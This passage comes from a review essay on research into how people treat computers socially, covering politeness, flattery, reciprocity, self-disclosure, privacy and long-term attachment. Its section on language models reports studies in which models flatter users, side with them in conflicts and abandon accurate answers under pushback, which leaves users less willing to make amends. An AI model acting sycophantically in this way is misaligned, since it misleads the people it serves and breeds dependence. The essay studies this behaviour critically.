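where n is the number of people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of reaching it. A medium effect of 0.5 requires about 63 people per group, and Heyselaar's exact calculation gave 64. If n is 10 instead, the formula gives a *d* of about 1.25, and the exact figure, which allows for the extra uncertainty of small samples, is 1.32. The table gives exact figures for several group sizes that come up below.

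| People per group | True *d* that the experiment detects 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a true *d* of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 18% |
| 14 | 1.10 | 25% |
| 19 | 0.93 | 32% |
| 50 | 0.57 | 70% |
| 64 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 650 | 0.16 | over 99% |

An experiment with ten people per group can reliably detect only very large effects. It will also exaggerate any smaller effect it detects, because with groups this small a result is significant only if the observed *d* is at least 0.94. If the true politeness effect in 1994 was 0.5, fewer than one in five such experiments would have detected it, and those that did would have reported an effect nearly twice the true size or larger.

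The 95% confidence interval around Heyselaar's result runs from about −0.4 to 0.3. This rules out anything near the original 1.6 and makes 0.5 very unlikely, but her participants may still have been slightly polite.

### Why the politeness effect disappeared

Luck is a poor explanation for the 1994 result. If people were never polite to computers, a *t* as large as 3.5 would turn up only about three times in a thousand experiments. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) reported the same pattern in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, which describes two studies of 30 people each, one with text and one with a computer voice. The text study is probably the 1994 experiment written up in full, since Heyselaar's account of the procedure quotes the 1999 article. If so, the article adds one further success, from the same laboratory.

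Later attempts to reproduce the result of Nass and colleagues were less successful. A database of replications lists one failed attempt, which Leichtmann and Nitsch made with a robot in 2020. Chiasson (2004) tested both politeness and praise with children and adults, and concluded that the media equation is "not as useful as previously thought". She left open whether the effects were absent or just too small for her study to detect. These findings are roughly what one would expect if the original effect was real but much smaller than first reported.

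Heyselaar instead prefers to explain the original result as a novelty effect, a response that fades as people grow used to a technology. Stanford students in the early 1990s used computers to type documents and e-mails, but they had hardly ever used one that commented on their performance. She cites robot tutors whose advantage over ordinary teaching disappeared after three weeks, and a chatbot whose users liked it less with each conversation. She also argues that the experiments supporting CASA tended to use technology that was new at the time, such as a talking navigation system in 2005.

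Heyselaar decides after the fact which technologies were new, which weakens this argument. She counts a text chatbot in 2003 as familiar and a lost robot asking for help in 2016 as novel, and the results then fit her argument. But few people had talked to a chatbot in 2003. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to ask participants how unusual the machine seemed and check whether those who found it more unusual were more polite.

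Gambino and colleagues suggest a related explanation that doesn't depend on novelty: people have learned separate habits for dealing with machines, which they apply as automatically as they apply manners to people. Someone who has closed thousands of pop-up requests for a rating may no longer feel the need to be tactful when giving feedback to a computer. This explanation is plausible but not yet detailed enough to predict which social rules people will keep or drop.

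The last possible explanation is that participants in 2022 thought the two computers were connected. Many people now assume that all computers share data, so Heyselaar's participants may have thought that the first computer would have access to ratings typed into the second, and been polite in both rooms. The averages fit this explanation well. The rating on the other computer rose to 5.7, whereas if people had simply stopped being polite, the rating on the same computer should have fallen towards 4.5. This is weak evidence, though, because Dutch students in 2022 may just have liked the session more than Stanford students did. The paper questionnaire from the original experiment could have helped to test the explanation, since nobody expects a sheet of paper to send data to a computer. Heyselaar left it out because any difference might have come from the change of medium.

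These explanations have different consequences for CASA. If people were polite in both rooms, the theory is unaffected. If novelty or learning removed the effect, the evolutionary explanation is wrong, or at least incomplete, because brains did not evolve between 1994 and 2022. If the original estimate was inflated, the mechanism may exist but be too weak to matter much in practice. Inflation is probably the main explanation, because the small groups made an exaggerated estimate likely, but the effect could easily have faded somewhat too.

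### Flattery and returned favours

CASA research examined flattery as well as politeness. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested whether people respond to flattery from a computer by having 41 participants play a guessing game with it. The player thought of an animal and answered yes-or-no questions until the computer guessed it, according to *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果*, a Japanese article on computer messages and users' moods. Participants received sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback, and those in the flattery group knew that the praise was unrelated to their performance.

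The flattered participants still felt better than people who got neutral feedback, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. They responded similarly to people who received sincere praise. In *AI’s Honey Trap*, Mishra (2024) recalls a comparable result from an experiment he published in 2006, in which people responded more positively to praise than to criticism from a very basic text program.

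Fogg and Nass's best-supported finding is that people enjoyed praise from a computer even when they knew it was empty. They also concluded that flattery from computers has the same general effects as flattery from humans, but their experiment could not directly show this because it included no human flatterer. The comparison relied on earlier research about people. The similarity they reported between the effects of flattery and sincere praise is also uncertain, because an experiment with groups of about 14 people would fail to detect a medium-sized difference three times out of four.

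*How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) describes an experiment that measured what people did as well as what they said. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to four groups. Each participant first used a computer to search for information, and the results were either very useful or mediocre. In an apparently unrelated second task, participants could help a computer build a colour palette by making as many on-screen colour comparisons as they liked. Half worked on the computer that had done the search, and half on another, identical computer.

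Among people who had received useful results, those who stayed with the same computer completed an average of 11.0 comparisons, while those who switched completed 5.9. Those who stayed also spent longer on the task, 104 seconds against 60, and got more of the comparisons right. But after a mediocre search, people who stayed with the same computer did less accurate work than those who switched, which Fogg and Nass called retaliation.

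The size of the effect is hard to judge from the published statistics. The report gives a *t* of 14.60 for the number of comparisons, which with 19 people per group would mean a *d* of 4.7, too large to be believable. The figure may be an *F* statistic, which is the square of *t* in a comparison like this, and *d* would then be about 1.2. Even this is probably too high, for the same reason as in the politeness experiment.

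It is also unclear whether participants were returning a favour. Someone who has just seen a computer produce good search results may expect it to make good use of their colour comparisons, and so take more trouble over them. After poor results, the same person might reasonably decide that the effort would be wasted. People treat tools this way too, without applying any social rule. To separate the two explanations, the experimenters would have needed a computer that was helpful but obviously bad at colour, or one that was unhelpful but obviously good at it.

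### Flattery from language models

Flattery from computers matters more now that language models can apply it to users' actual decisions. The computer in the 1997 study complimented people on a guessing game, while a current model can tell someone they were right to stop speaking to their sister. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) notes that a human flatterer wants something and onlookers may object, whereas a model's sycophancy comes from its training and usually has no witnesses. Models also tend to give up a position when a user pushes back.

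*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiments on how sycophancy affects people's judgement. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model over eight rounds. The model took the user's side in only half of these conversations.

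People who received sycophantic responses, which took their side, rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, trusted the model more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in a conflict, half of those who had received sycophantic responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

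In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues made a comparison missing from the 1990s work by showing 801 people a reply to an imagined dilemma and telling them it came from either a human or an AI. The wording was the same in both cases. Readers trusted the supposed human more and thought the advice was better, but a flattering reply swayed their judgement about as much when they believed it came from an AI as when they believed it came from a human. This supports an important part of CASA, that a social message can influence people even when they know a machine produced it.

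These experiments compared a model that approved of the user with one that disapproved, so some of the difference may come from the effect of criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral model as the comparison. In one experiment with 391 people, those who discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic model felt more emotionally supported (*d* = 0.54) and more validated (*d* = 0.73) than those who talked to a neutral one, but did not find its information more useful. When 500 other people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them or found it easy to talk to.

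In another experiment, with 1,364 participants, the same researchers had people talk to a model every other day for three weeks. If people liked a flattering model mainly because it was new, the appeal should have worn off, but participants felt slightly more understood as the weeks passed. The increase was steeper with the sycophantic model, even though the software kept no memory of earlier conversations. Other reactions, such as how good people felt afterwards, stayed level or declined a little. By the end, people with the sycophantic model were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with other people. Three weeks is too short to rule out a slower decline in the appeal, and many participants were probably already used to chatbots.

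### Whether users see through it

The participants in the 1997 experiment liked flattery that they knew was empty. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether people are similarly influenced by sycophantic language models despite being warned. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic model, with one of three warnings or no warning in a banner above the chat. A banner that said only that the chatbot was an AI had no measurable effect. Stronger banners warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when the users were wrong lowered trust in the model and willingness to return to it, but did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

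The researchers describe this as a gap between perception and influence, but the gap in their results seems smaller than the title implies. The strongest warning reduced trust in the model's competence by a *d* of 0.11, which was statistically significant, and reduced people's sense of being right by 0.09, which was not. These effects are nearly the same size, so the data don't show that warnings protect people's judgement any less than they reduce trust. The data do rule out any large benefit from the warnings, which is the important point for legislators who want to rely on them.

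Flattery can also backfire. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a model that either praised them or kept a neutral tone, and either adopted their opinion or stayed balanced. When the model praised people, they rated it less authentic if it also agreed with them (3.55 on a seven-point scale) than if it stayed balanced (4.03). When its tone was neutral, they rated it more authentic if it agreed (4.09) than if it stayed balanced (3.71). People who found the model less authentic also tended to trust it less. The statistical evidence for this reversal is fairly weak, and participants barely noticed the difference in tone. If the result holds up, sycophancy would be most effective when the model agrees with people without praising them.

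Ordinary models may already be about as agreeable as most users want. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared a model's default version with two sycophantic versions and an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user pressed for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the most sycophantic 8.7%. They then had about 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions, and about 200 others get help writing emails.

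People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and as less trustworthy than the default. They rated the default much the same as the sycophantic versions. With roughly 50 people per version, each study could have missed modest differences. Even so, a developer choosing among the four versions by user approval would have had reason to reject the most accurate one. Naveed and Fain found no clear differences in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their finished emails, so the harm that Cheng and colleagues found in personal conflicts may not extend to every kind of task.

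### Computers compared with people

Most of the 1990s experiments compared one computer with another, so they could show that people apply *some* social rules to machines, but not that people apply them as strongly as they do to each other. Two later studies challenged the stronger claim. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, used a structured text conversation to argue that people behave differently with computers than with other people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants worked harder to engage or appease an interviewer they believed was human.

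*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines 468 effect sizes from 146 studies from 2003 to 2024. Each study compared people's responses to a human partner with their responses to an equally well-performing artificial one, such as a chatbot, virtual character or robot. Without this matching, a preference for humans might only reflect the machine's worse performance at the task.

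People behaved less prosocially towards artificial partners than human ones, for instance by sharing less money in economic games, and the difference was medium to large. They also felt less guilt and moral obligation towards artificial partners, found them somewhat less likeable and competent, and held them less responsible for what happened. But Zhou and colleagues found no significant average difference in trust, rapport, satisfaction, willingness to interact again, or how much people disclosed about themselves.

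These findings contradict the strong form of the media equation, that people treat media just like real people, but a weaker form still holds. People seem willing to rely on a machine and can enjoy its company about as much as a person's, but they feel they owe it less. This pattern fits the proposal by Gambino and colleagues that people have learned separate habits for machines. It is also compatible with the reciprocity experiment, since someone may do more for a helpful computer than for an unfamiliar one and still do much less than they would for a person. The idea that people are automatically polite to computers is harder to reconcile with the abuse many users have typed at chatbots.

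The findings of similarity should be read with some caution. The evidence on trust was strong when researchers measured behavior, such as taking a risk on a partner's advice, but ambiguous when they asked people to rate their trust. Results for these ratings also varied widely between studies, so an average difference near zero may hide situations in which people prefer humans and others in which they prefer machines. The situation also mattered for likeability. People liked artificial partners less in games and customer service, but not significantly less in teaching, the setting of the original politeness experiment. The studies stop in 2024 and include rule-based programs, so the averages may not describe how people react to the models of 2026.

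Designers can change some of these reactions by making a chatbot seem more human. Klein's (2025) meta-analysis, *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, examined how such cues affect people's responses to text chatbots, whereas Zhou and colleagues compared chatbots with people. One common cue is a conversational style of writing. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeated a 2019 study of customer-service chatbots and found that this style still made the chatbot feel more like a real social presence, which in turn improved people's attitude to the brand. The effects were generally smaller than in 2019, however, and the style made no significant overall difference to how warm or competent the chatbot seemed.

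## Comparisons of what people tell a computer and a person

Since the 1960s, doctors and survey researchers have suspected that people will tell a computer things they would hide from a person. Zhou and colleagues found no significant average difference in disclosure, which does not support this idea, but the older evidence is more supportive. Much of it comes from programs that interviewed patients or gave them questionnaires. These programs were worse at conversation than ELIZA but better suited to research, because researchers could ask the same questions through a doctor, a paper form or a computer.

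### Computers that took medical histories

Warner Slack, a physician at the University of Wisconsin, began using a computer to take medical histories in the mid-1960s. The program displayed a question, the patient pressed a key to answer, and the answer determined which question came next. In 1968 Slack and his colleague Van Cura suggested that a computer might get more accurate answers to potentially embarrassing questions.

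An early computer interview for people with epilepsy collected more information than the ordinary medical history. The two records contradicted each other on incontinence and medication, which some patients may find awkward to discuss with a doctor, so the results seemed to fit this suggestion. But the computer also consistently recorded when a symptom was absent, which doctors often leave out of their notes. A computer's record can therefore be fuller just because the program never skips a question, even if the patient has confided nothing extra.

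In 1973 the psychiatrist John Greist and his colleagues published a paper on a computer interview for predicting suicide risk. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) cites it as reporting that patients liked computer interviews and gave honest answers. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) cites it for the stronger claim that people answered questions about suicidal thoughts more honestly to a computer than with traditional methods. Greater honesty is hard to establish because nobody can check a private thought against a record. Researchers can only count how many such thoughts people admit to, and assume that people rarely invent them. That assumption is reasonable for suicidal thoughts, but less so for, say, the number of sexual partners, which some people exaggerate.

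*Psychiatrists and a computer as interrogators of patients with alcohol-related illnesses* (1977) has the best design of these early studies. Thirty-six men on their first visit to an alcohol clinic each had three interviews, two with different psychiatrists and one with a computer, covering 72 points about their drinking and symptoms. The design is good because the two human interviews allowed the researchers to measure how much people's accounts of their drinking ordinarily vary from one telling to the next. The computer's findings agreed quite well with the psychiatrists', and its estimated error rate was very similar to theirs. But the men reported drinking significantly more when the computer asked. Since people usually understate how much they drink, the higher figures were probably closer to the truth.

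In *Can a Computer Reliably Elicit an Alcohol History?*, Bernadt, Daniels and colleagues (1989) repeated the comparison with 102 patients, a nurse and, for 48 of the patients, a psychiatrist. The computer's histories matched the nurse's and the psychiatrist's about as closely as those matched each other. This is a good reason to trust a computer to take an alcohol history, but it doesn't show whether patients were franker with it. If every patient reported two more drinks a day to the computer than to the nurse, the two sets of histories would still rank the patients in the same order.

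### Why the choice of comparison changes the answer

Weisband and Kiesler combined 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994, which together used 100 measures of disclosure. Some forms asked about criminal records or mental illness, and others only about consumer complaints. On average, people disclosed more to the computer (*d* = 0.33, 95% CI 0.28 to 0.39).

The interval is narrow, but the studies' results varied far more than it suggests. *Q*, a statistic that measures this variation, was 339.73, when it would have been around 38 if the 39 studies had differed only by chance. By a standard formula, (339.73 − 38) / 339.73, about 89% of the variation between the studies came from something other than chance. Weisband and Kiesler had to remove six studies before the rest were reasonably consistent, and the average then fell to 0.21. They also grouped the studies by their features to look for the source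 of the variation.

| Group of studies | Extra disclosure to the computer (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Computer compared with a face-to-face interviewer | 0.62 |
| Computer compared with a paper form | 0.20 |
| Sensitive questions | 0.35 |
| Other questions | 0.16 |
| People alone at the computer | 0.26 |
| Other people present | 0.15 |
| Published 1969–1982 | 0.63 |
| Published 1983–1986 | 0.28 |
| Published 1987–1991 | 0.44 |

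The difference in disclosure between computer and interviewer was three times as large as the difference between computer and paper. If disclosure follows a bell curve, a *d* of 0.62 means that the average person at a computer disclosed more than 73% of the people who faced an interviewer did. Against paper, the figure is 58%, where 50% would mean no difference.

The overall average therefore depends heavily on which comparisons researchers made. Fifteen were with interviewers and 30 with paper. Weighting the two effects by the number of comparisons gives (15 × 0.62 + 30 × 0.20) / 45 = 0.34, almost exactly the published average. If the proportions were reversed, the average would be 0.48. Neither average would help a clinic decide whether to buy computers. A clinic where nurses ask about drug use could expect patients to admit noticeably more to a computer, while one that uses a paper form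 should expect little change.

The figures also suggest that people disclose more to a computer mainly because no interviewer is present. The computer's advantage was 0.62 over an interviewer but only 0.20 over a paper form, which also removes the interviewer. On these figures, removing the interviewer accounts for roughly two-thirds of the computer's advantage. The estimate is rough because the two numbers come mostly from different studies, but it fits the field's oldest anecdote, in which Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room.

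The advantage also shrank over the years, though not smoothly. Studies from 1992 to 1994 found significantly less extra disclosure than those from 1969–1982 or 1987–1991. Later studies asked fewer sensitive questions and used fewer patients, who had shown the largest effects, but the decline remained when Weisband and Kiesler looked only at sensitive questions or only at patients. They suspected that people had become more familiar with computers and more careful with them. This explanation resembles Heyselaar's for the disappearance of politeness and has a similar weakness. Students knew more about computers than most adults at the time, yet the effect was no smaller among students (0.29) than among other adults who were not patients (0.16).

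They also suggested that computer forms had become more like paper ones. Many early programs didn't let people go back and change an answer, so some of the extra disclosure may have been admissions people would have deleted if they could.

In 1999 Weisband and Kiesler published a larger meta-analysis with Wendy Richman and Fritz Drasgow, covering 61 studies and 673 effect sizes. This time they examined how much people distorted their answers to look good, and found almost no overall difference between computer and paper questionnaires. But people distorted their answers less on the computer when they were alone and could go back to earlier questions. This counts against the idea that people admitted more on early computer forms because they couldn't go back.

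The 1999 result is consistent with the 1996 one, though it is sometimes treated as a refutation. The 1996 figure of 0.33 combined comparisons with interviewers and comparisons with paper forms, and the effect for paper alone was already small. Together, the two analyses make a fairly strong case that a computer form has little or no advantage over a paper one. The advantage over a face-to-face interviewer largely remains, at least for sensitive questions.

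### Fear of being judged

A human interviewer differs from a computer in many ways, such as having a face, a voice and the ability to be shocked. To find out whether fear of judgement explains why people tell them different things, researchers need to change only what people believe about who is listening. The experiment by Gratch and colleagues came close to doing this.

The researchers recruited 239 adults through the advertising website Craigslist for a health-screening interview with SimSensei, an animated woman on a screen. She asked questions aloud, nodded, and offered remarks such as "I'm sorry to hear that". The interview began with small talk, moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended with pleasant topics. The researchers told some participants that a computer was running the interview, and others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was controlling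 SimSensei like a puppet. Independently of what they were told, some participants had a human operator, who chose SimSensei's questions and reactions from a prepared library, and the rest had a fully automatic version.

People who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged than those who believed a person was in control (average scores of 16.54 and 18.61). They also scored lower on a questionnaire measuring how favourably people present themselves (56.29 against 59.76). Whether a human was actually operating SimSensei made no difference to either score, although people found the system easier to use when one was. One participant who believed people were listening complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

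The paper reports a *d* of 0.75 for fear of judgement, but its other statistics imply an effect about half that size. The reported *F* of 4.90, with 130 degrees of freedom, implies a *d* of about 2 × √4.90 / √130, or 0.39, and the averages and their standard errors give much the same figure. An effect of this size would still be useful in a clinic, but the statistical evidence is weak, with *p* values of 0.03 and 0.05 for the two differences.

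The researchers excluded more than a third of the participants from the analysis, some because the software had failed or the operator had learned what the participant believed, and others because they had not believed what the researchers told them. Excluding the disbelievers is understandable in an experiment about belief, but it left two groups that were no longer fully random. People who accept that a computer is holding a fluent spoken conversation with them may differ from those who doubt it.

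The scores also describe how people felt, not what they revealed. The university's news site, USC Today, reported that people had been more honest about their symptoms, but nobody compared their answers with medical records. The journal version of the study, published the same year, has better evidence on this point. People who thought they were talking to a computer showed more intense sadness, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

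The experiment is also limited because the human in it was an unseen stranger watching through a camera, who makes a worse confidant than a doctor across a desk. The participant who complained about the listeners found the arrangement "weird" because they were strangers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a hidden audience makes people more guarded, but weaker evidence that they would rather confide in a machine than in a human who is openly present.

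If fear of judgement stops people from confiding, giving a computer a face could bring some of that fear back. Weisband and Kiesler describe an experiment by Lee Sproull and colleagues in which people answered a computer "counsellor" shown either as a talking face or as text on a screen. They revealed less to the face and liked it less. Gratch and colleagues mention a study by Vardoulakis in which people who met a virtual human repeatedly gave increasingly flattering accounts of themselves, while people using a text system became less concerned with looking good. These results suggest that plain text, which ELIZA used by necessity, may be a better medium for embarrassing confessions than the animated characters engineers later built.

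### Trading one confidence for another

People also disclose more when the other party has disclosed something first. Returning a disclosure is a social rule among humans, and Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, found that people also follow it with computers. Before asking a personal question, the computer in her study presented information about itself. For example, it stated that most users never needed its full speed, so it rarely lived up to its potential, and then asked about the person's biggest disappointment in life.

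People were also more willing to reveal intimate information if the computer's questions became more personal gradually. In another experiment, she found that exchanging intimate information with a computer could affect how consumers behaved towards it afterwards. Her results are similar to those of Fogg and Nass's reciprocity experiments, in which people did more work for a computer that had helped them.

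Moon's explanation and fear of judgement have opposite implications for design. If people hold back because they fear judgement, a computer should seem as little like a person as possible, but such a computer would have nothing to confide and so could not prompt people to confide in return. Her result also has a less social explanation. A computer that talks about its unused potential gives an example of the kind of answer expected, and people may simply follow it. An experimenter could test this by showing participants a sample answer from a previous user. If that worked as well as the computer's own "confession", the result could be explained without assuming that people felt they owed the machine anything.

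Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, studied people exchanging confidences with text from a language model. They used a well-known method for making strangers feel close, in which two people answer increasingly personal questions and read each other's replies. The participants, German university students, believed they were chatting live with another student, but the researchers had collected all the replies beforehand, half from real students in a laboratory and half from PaLM 2, a Google model. They told the model only to invent six typical students and answer the questions as those students.

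On personal topics, such as a most treasured memory, participants felt closer to the invented students than to the real ones (an average of 4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-point scale). This difference did not appear in small talk. The model's replies were not significantly longer, but they scored higher on self-disclosure (38.0 against 32.3). Participants who read them also disclosed slightly more (34.8 against 33.3), though this difference barely reached statistical significance.

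This fits Moon's finding, but the partner's disclosure accounted for only about 3% of the variation in participants' own. The measure of disclosure is also crude, since it is based on the share of words that refer to the self, emotions or social life. "My friends and I love cheerful films" would score far higher than "The biopsy found a tumour".

The comparison with humans was not quite fair either. The real students wrote their replies knowing that somebody in the same room would read them, so they had reason to be guarded. PaLM 2 had no reputation to protect and no real memories to be embarrassed by. Kleinert and colleagues point out that disclosure is risky for a person but not for a model. PaLM 2 may have done better in the exchange of personal disclosures because it made its own up.

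### Partners labelled as human or AI

In another experiment, Kleinert and colleagues told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was human, again using both AI and human replies. The AI label reduced closeness from 4.17 to 3.72 and the average length of participants' answers from 198 words to 182. Self-disclosure scores were about 34.1 in both groups. The score is relative to length, so people who thought they were writing to an AI used about the same proportion of personal words. But they wrote about 8% less, so they probably revealed a little less in total.

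The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", but the data do not establish this. That claim requires evidence that the label changed the model's advantage over the real students, and the test for such a change was not significant (*p* = 0.155). People did feel less close to a partner labelled as AI, whether the model or a student had written the replies. Even so, people with an AI-labelled partner felt about one point closer at the end than at the start.

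*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a much smaller experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues. Each of 22 people talked to two identical scripted bots about everyday subjects such as work, health and personal goals. The researchers introduced one bot as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. People wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting. Yet most suspected that both partners were bots.

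Laban concludes that the introduction alone brought out a more social response, without deceiving anyone. CASA would predict this. But the study had few participants, and each saw both versions and could probably guess what the researchers were comparing, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The other measures were also mixed. People used more emotional language with D12 and rated it slightly friendlier, so it isn't clear that they told Sam more of what mattered.

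In these two experiments, people gave longer answers when they believed they were talking to a human, while Gratch and colleagues found that people felt less fear when they believed they were talking to a computer. Both findings can be right. Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis found that people feel less obligation towards artificial partners, which probably leads them to put less effort into answers about hobbies or career goals. Fear of judgement matters more when the answer is embarrassing. For example, someone might write at length about their job to a research assistant but still prefer to tell a computer that they drink in the morning.

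If so, Zhou's average for disclosure may hide both patterns. Researchers could check this by asking the same people both dull and shameful questions under both labels, and counting the facts they reveal instead of the words. For now, the evidence gives developers no good reason to pass a chatbot off as human to get people to open up, and users would have reason to object because fraudulent bots also pose as people.

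The evidence on current models is also indirect. The bots in the 2025 experiment followed a script, and PaLM 2's replies were written before the participants typed anything. Neither could respond to what someone had just confided, which is the main thing a current language model can do that a questionnaire can't. A good follow-up question may draw out far more than labeling the listener as a computer or a person does.

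### Confiding in a system that keeps records

People may confide in a computer because nobody is listening at that moment, and give little thought to who will read their words later. Gratch and colleagues cite a survey method in which an interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know somebody will eventually open the envelope. A chatbot offers the same immediate privacy, but it can store the conversation for much longer than anyone would keep a survey form.

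Weisband and Kiesler warned in 1996 that if people have an "illusion of privacy" at a computer, computers offer a cheap way to get sensitive information out of them. They pointed out that many organisations considered anything on their computers their property, and that American courts could accept electronic forms as evidence. They gave the example of six assistants at the talent agency William Morris who lost their jobs after an administrator received, by mistake, e-mails in which they had been frank about their bosses.

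The researchers' own experiments had the same problem. Gratch and colleagues told some participants that a computer was running the interview when they were actually talking to a hidden human operator, who could see and hear them. The research needed this deception, and the team told participants the truth afterwards. A company could create the same false impression without lying, by giving its product a friendly manner and leaving the details of data storage to a privacy policy.

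Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, studied the effect of a chatbot promising to forget what people tell it. Participants had two scripted conversations on separate days, one about tastes and hobbies and the other about loneliness and broken relationships. For half of them, the bot introduced itself as a "friendly stranger" that would not remember what they said. For the rest, it introduced itself as a companion that would remember and get to know them better, and it displayed the first conversation when they returned for the second.

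When the loneliness conversation came first, people felt more comfortable disclosing to the stranger. When the hobbies conversation came first, this difference was no longer significant, and people enjoyed the companion more and were more eager to continue. This fits well with Moon's finding about the order of questions, since a gentle start made the more familiar partner acceptable. The stranger also said that forgetting would keep it from judging, so the experiment can't separate the appeal of being forgotten from that of not being judged.

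The bot's promise was not strictly true. Cox and colleagues logged every message in both groups to fix faults and count words, although they did not read the contents. Their participants came to no harm, but the case shows that users can infer little from what a chatbot says about its own memory. A bot may have no access to old conversations while its operator keeps them all. ChatGPT now offers both a memory that carries over between conversations and a temporary mode without one, and a user could easily assume that temporary chats leave no record. In 2025 a US court even ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as part of a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The order remained in force for several months.

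Weisband and Kiesler doubted that warnings would do much to make people more guarded with computers. In an unpublished study by Kiesler and two colleagues, a small picture of the interviewer on the screen did not make people more guarded, whereas a real interviewer in the room did. Earlier work by Kiesler and Sproull found that computer scientists disclosed even more on computer forms than other people did, although they presumably knew best where the answers went. If knowing the risk doesn't make experts careful, a notice above the chat window is unlikely to protect anybody else. Limits on what operators may keep, and for how long, would protect people whether or not they thought about storage while typing.

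Such limits have a drawback in medicine, where questions are usually asked so that somebody can act on the answers. A patient who admits to suicidal thoughts because no human seems to be listening may urgently need a human to read the transcript. A clinic can tell patients beforehand who will see their answers and when, and the sealed-envelope surveys suggest that many would still speak more freely than face to face.

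## Studies that followed users for weeks or months

Most of the experiments described so far lasted about an hour at most. They can show that people confide in a computer, but not that anyone is attached to it, because attachment takes time to form. To measure attachment, researchers have to let people come back, ask them the same questions again and see what happens when the contact ends. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), for instance, asks users to rate how restless or irritable they would become without access to their AI companion.

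First impressions can also be a poor guide to how users will feel later. In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005), Bickmore and Picard give the example of Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paperclip. They assume it did well in short tests, since Microsoft released it, yet many users came to loathe it. Ruo-Ning Li, who studies chatbots and loneliness at the University of British Columbia, told 404 Media that "making people feel momentarily happy is not that hard", and compared the effect to eating candy.

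### A month with an exercise coach

Bickmore and Picard built an animated exercise coach called Laura and recruited 101 adults who wanted to be more active. Laura spoke in a synthetic voice, and users replied by choosing from a menu of written phrases. The researchers randomly assigned people to a relational version of Laura, a plain version or no coach at all. Everyone recorded their exercise, wore a pedometer and could read advice about walking. Those assigned a coach also talked to Laura for about ten minutes a day for 30 days.

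Both versions discussed the user's progress and obstacles to exercise. The relational version also made small talk, joked, and sympathised if the user felt unwell. It addressed the user as a friend, referred to earlier conversations and asked when they would next talk. This version of Laura also moved closer on screen and gestured more. The plain version did almost none of this.

The main measure was a 36-statement questionnaire on the working alliance, which psychotherapists use to assess how well a therapist and client work together. The statements cover the bond between the two and their agreement on tasks and goals. Bickmore and Picard adapted them for a machine. They added "at least in the best way she can" to the statement that Laura and the user understood each other, so that people who knew software understands nothing could still agree honestly. Participants completed the questionnaire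 on days 7 and 27.

| Measure | Plain Laura | Relational Laura |
|---|---|---|
| Bond, day 7 (1–7) | 4.30 | 4.51 |
| Bond, day 27 (1–7) | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| Agreement on tasks, day 27 (1–7) | 5.11 | 5.21 |
| Agreement on goals, day 27 (1–7) | 4.86 | 4.86 |
| Liking for Laura, day 30 (1–7) | 4.61 | 5.21 |
| Wish to continue with Laura, day 30 (1–4) | 2.04 | 2.52 |
| Chose the sentimental farewell | 35% | 69% |

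The evidence for a stronger bond is weaker than the paper suggests. Bickmore and Picard report a *t* of 2.26 for the difference on day 27, which implies a *d* of about 0.6 with about 30 people per group. But their published averages and standard deviations give a *d* of about 0.3, too small to be statistically significant in groups of this size. They also used one-tailed tests, which make significance easier to reach because they count only differences in the predicted direction.

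The farewells are more convincing. On the last day, the menu offered "Bye" and "Take care Laura, I'll miss you", and people with the relational version were twice as likely to choose the second. Choosing it took only a click, and they had spent a month picking friendly replies from similar menus, so some may have done it out of habit. Three people also pleaded with the researchers to leave the system running, which is harder to dismiss. All three were from the relational group, about a tenth of its members.

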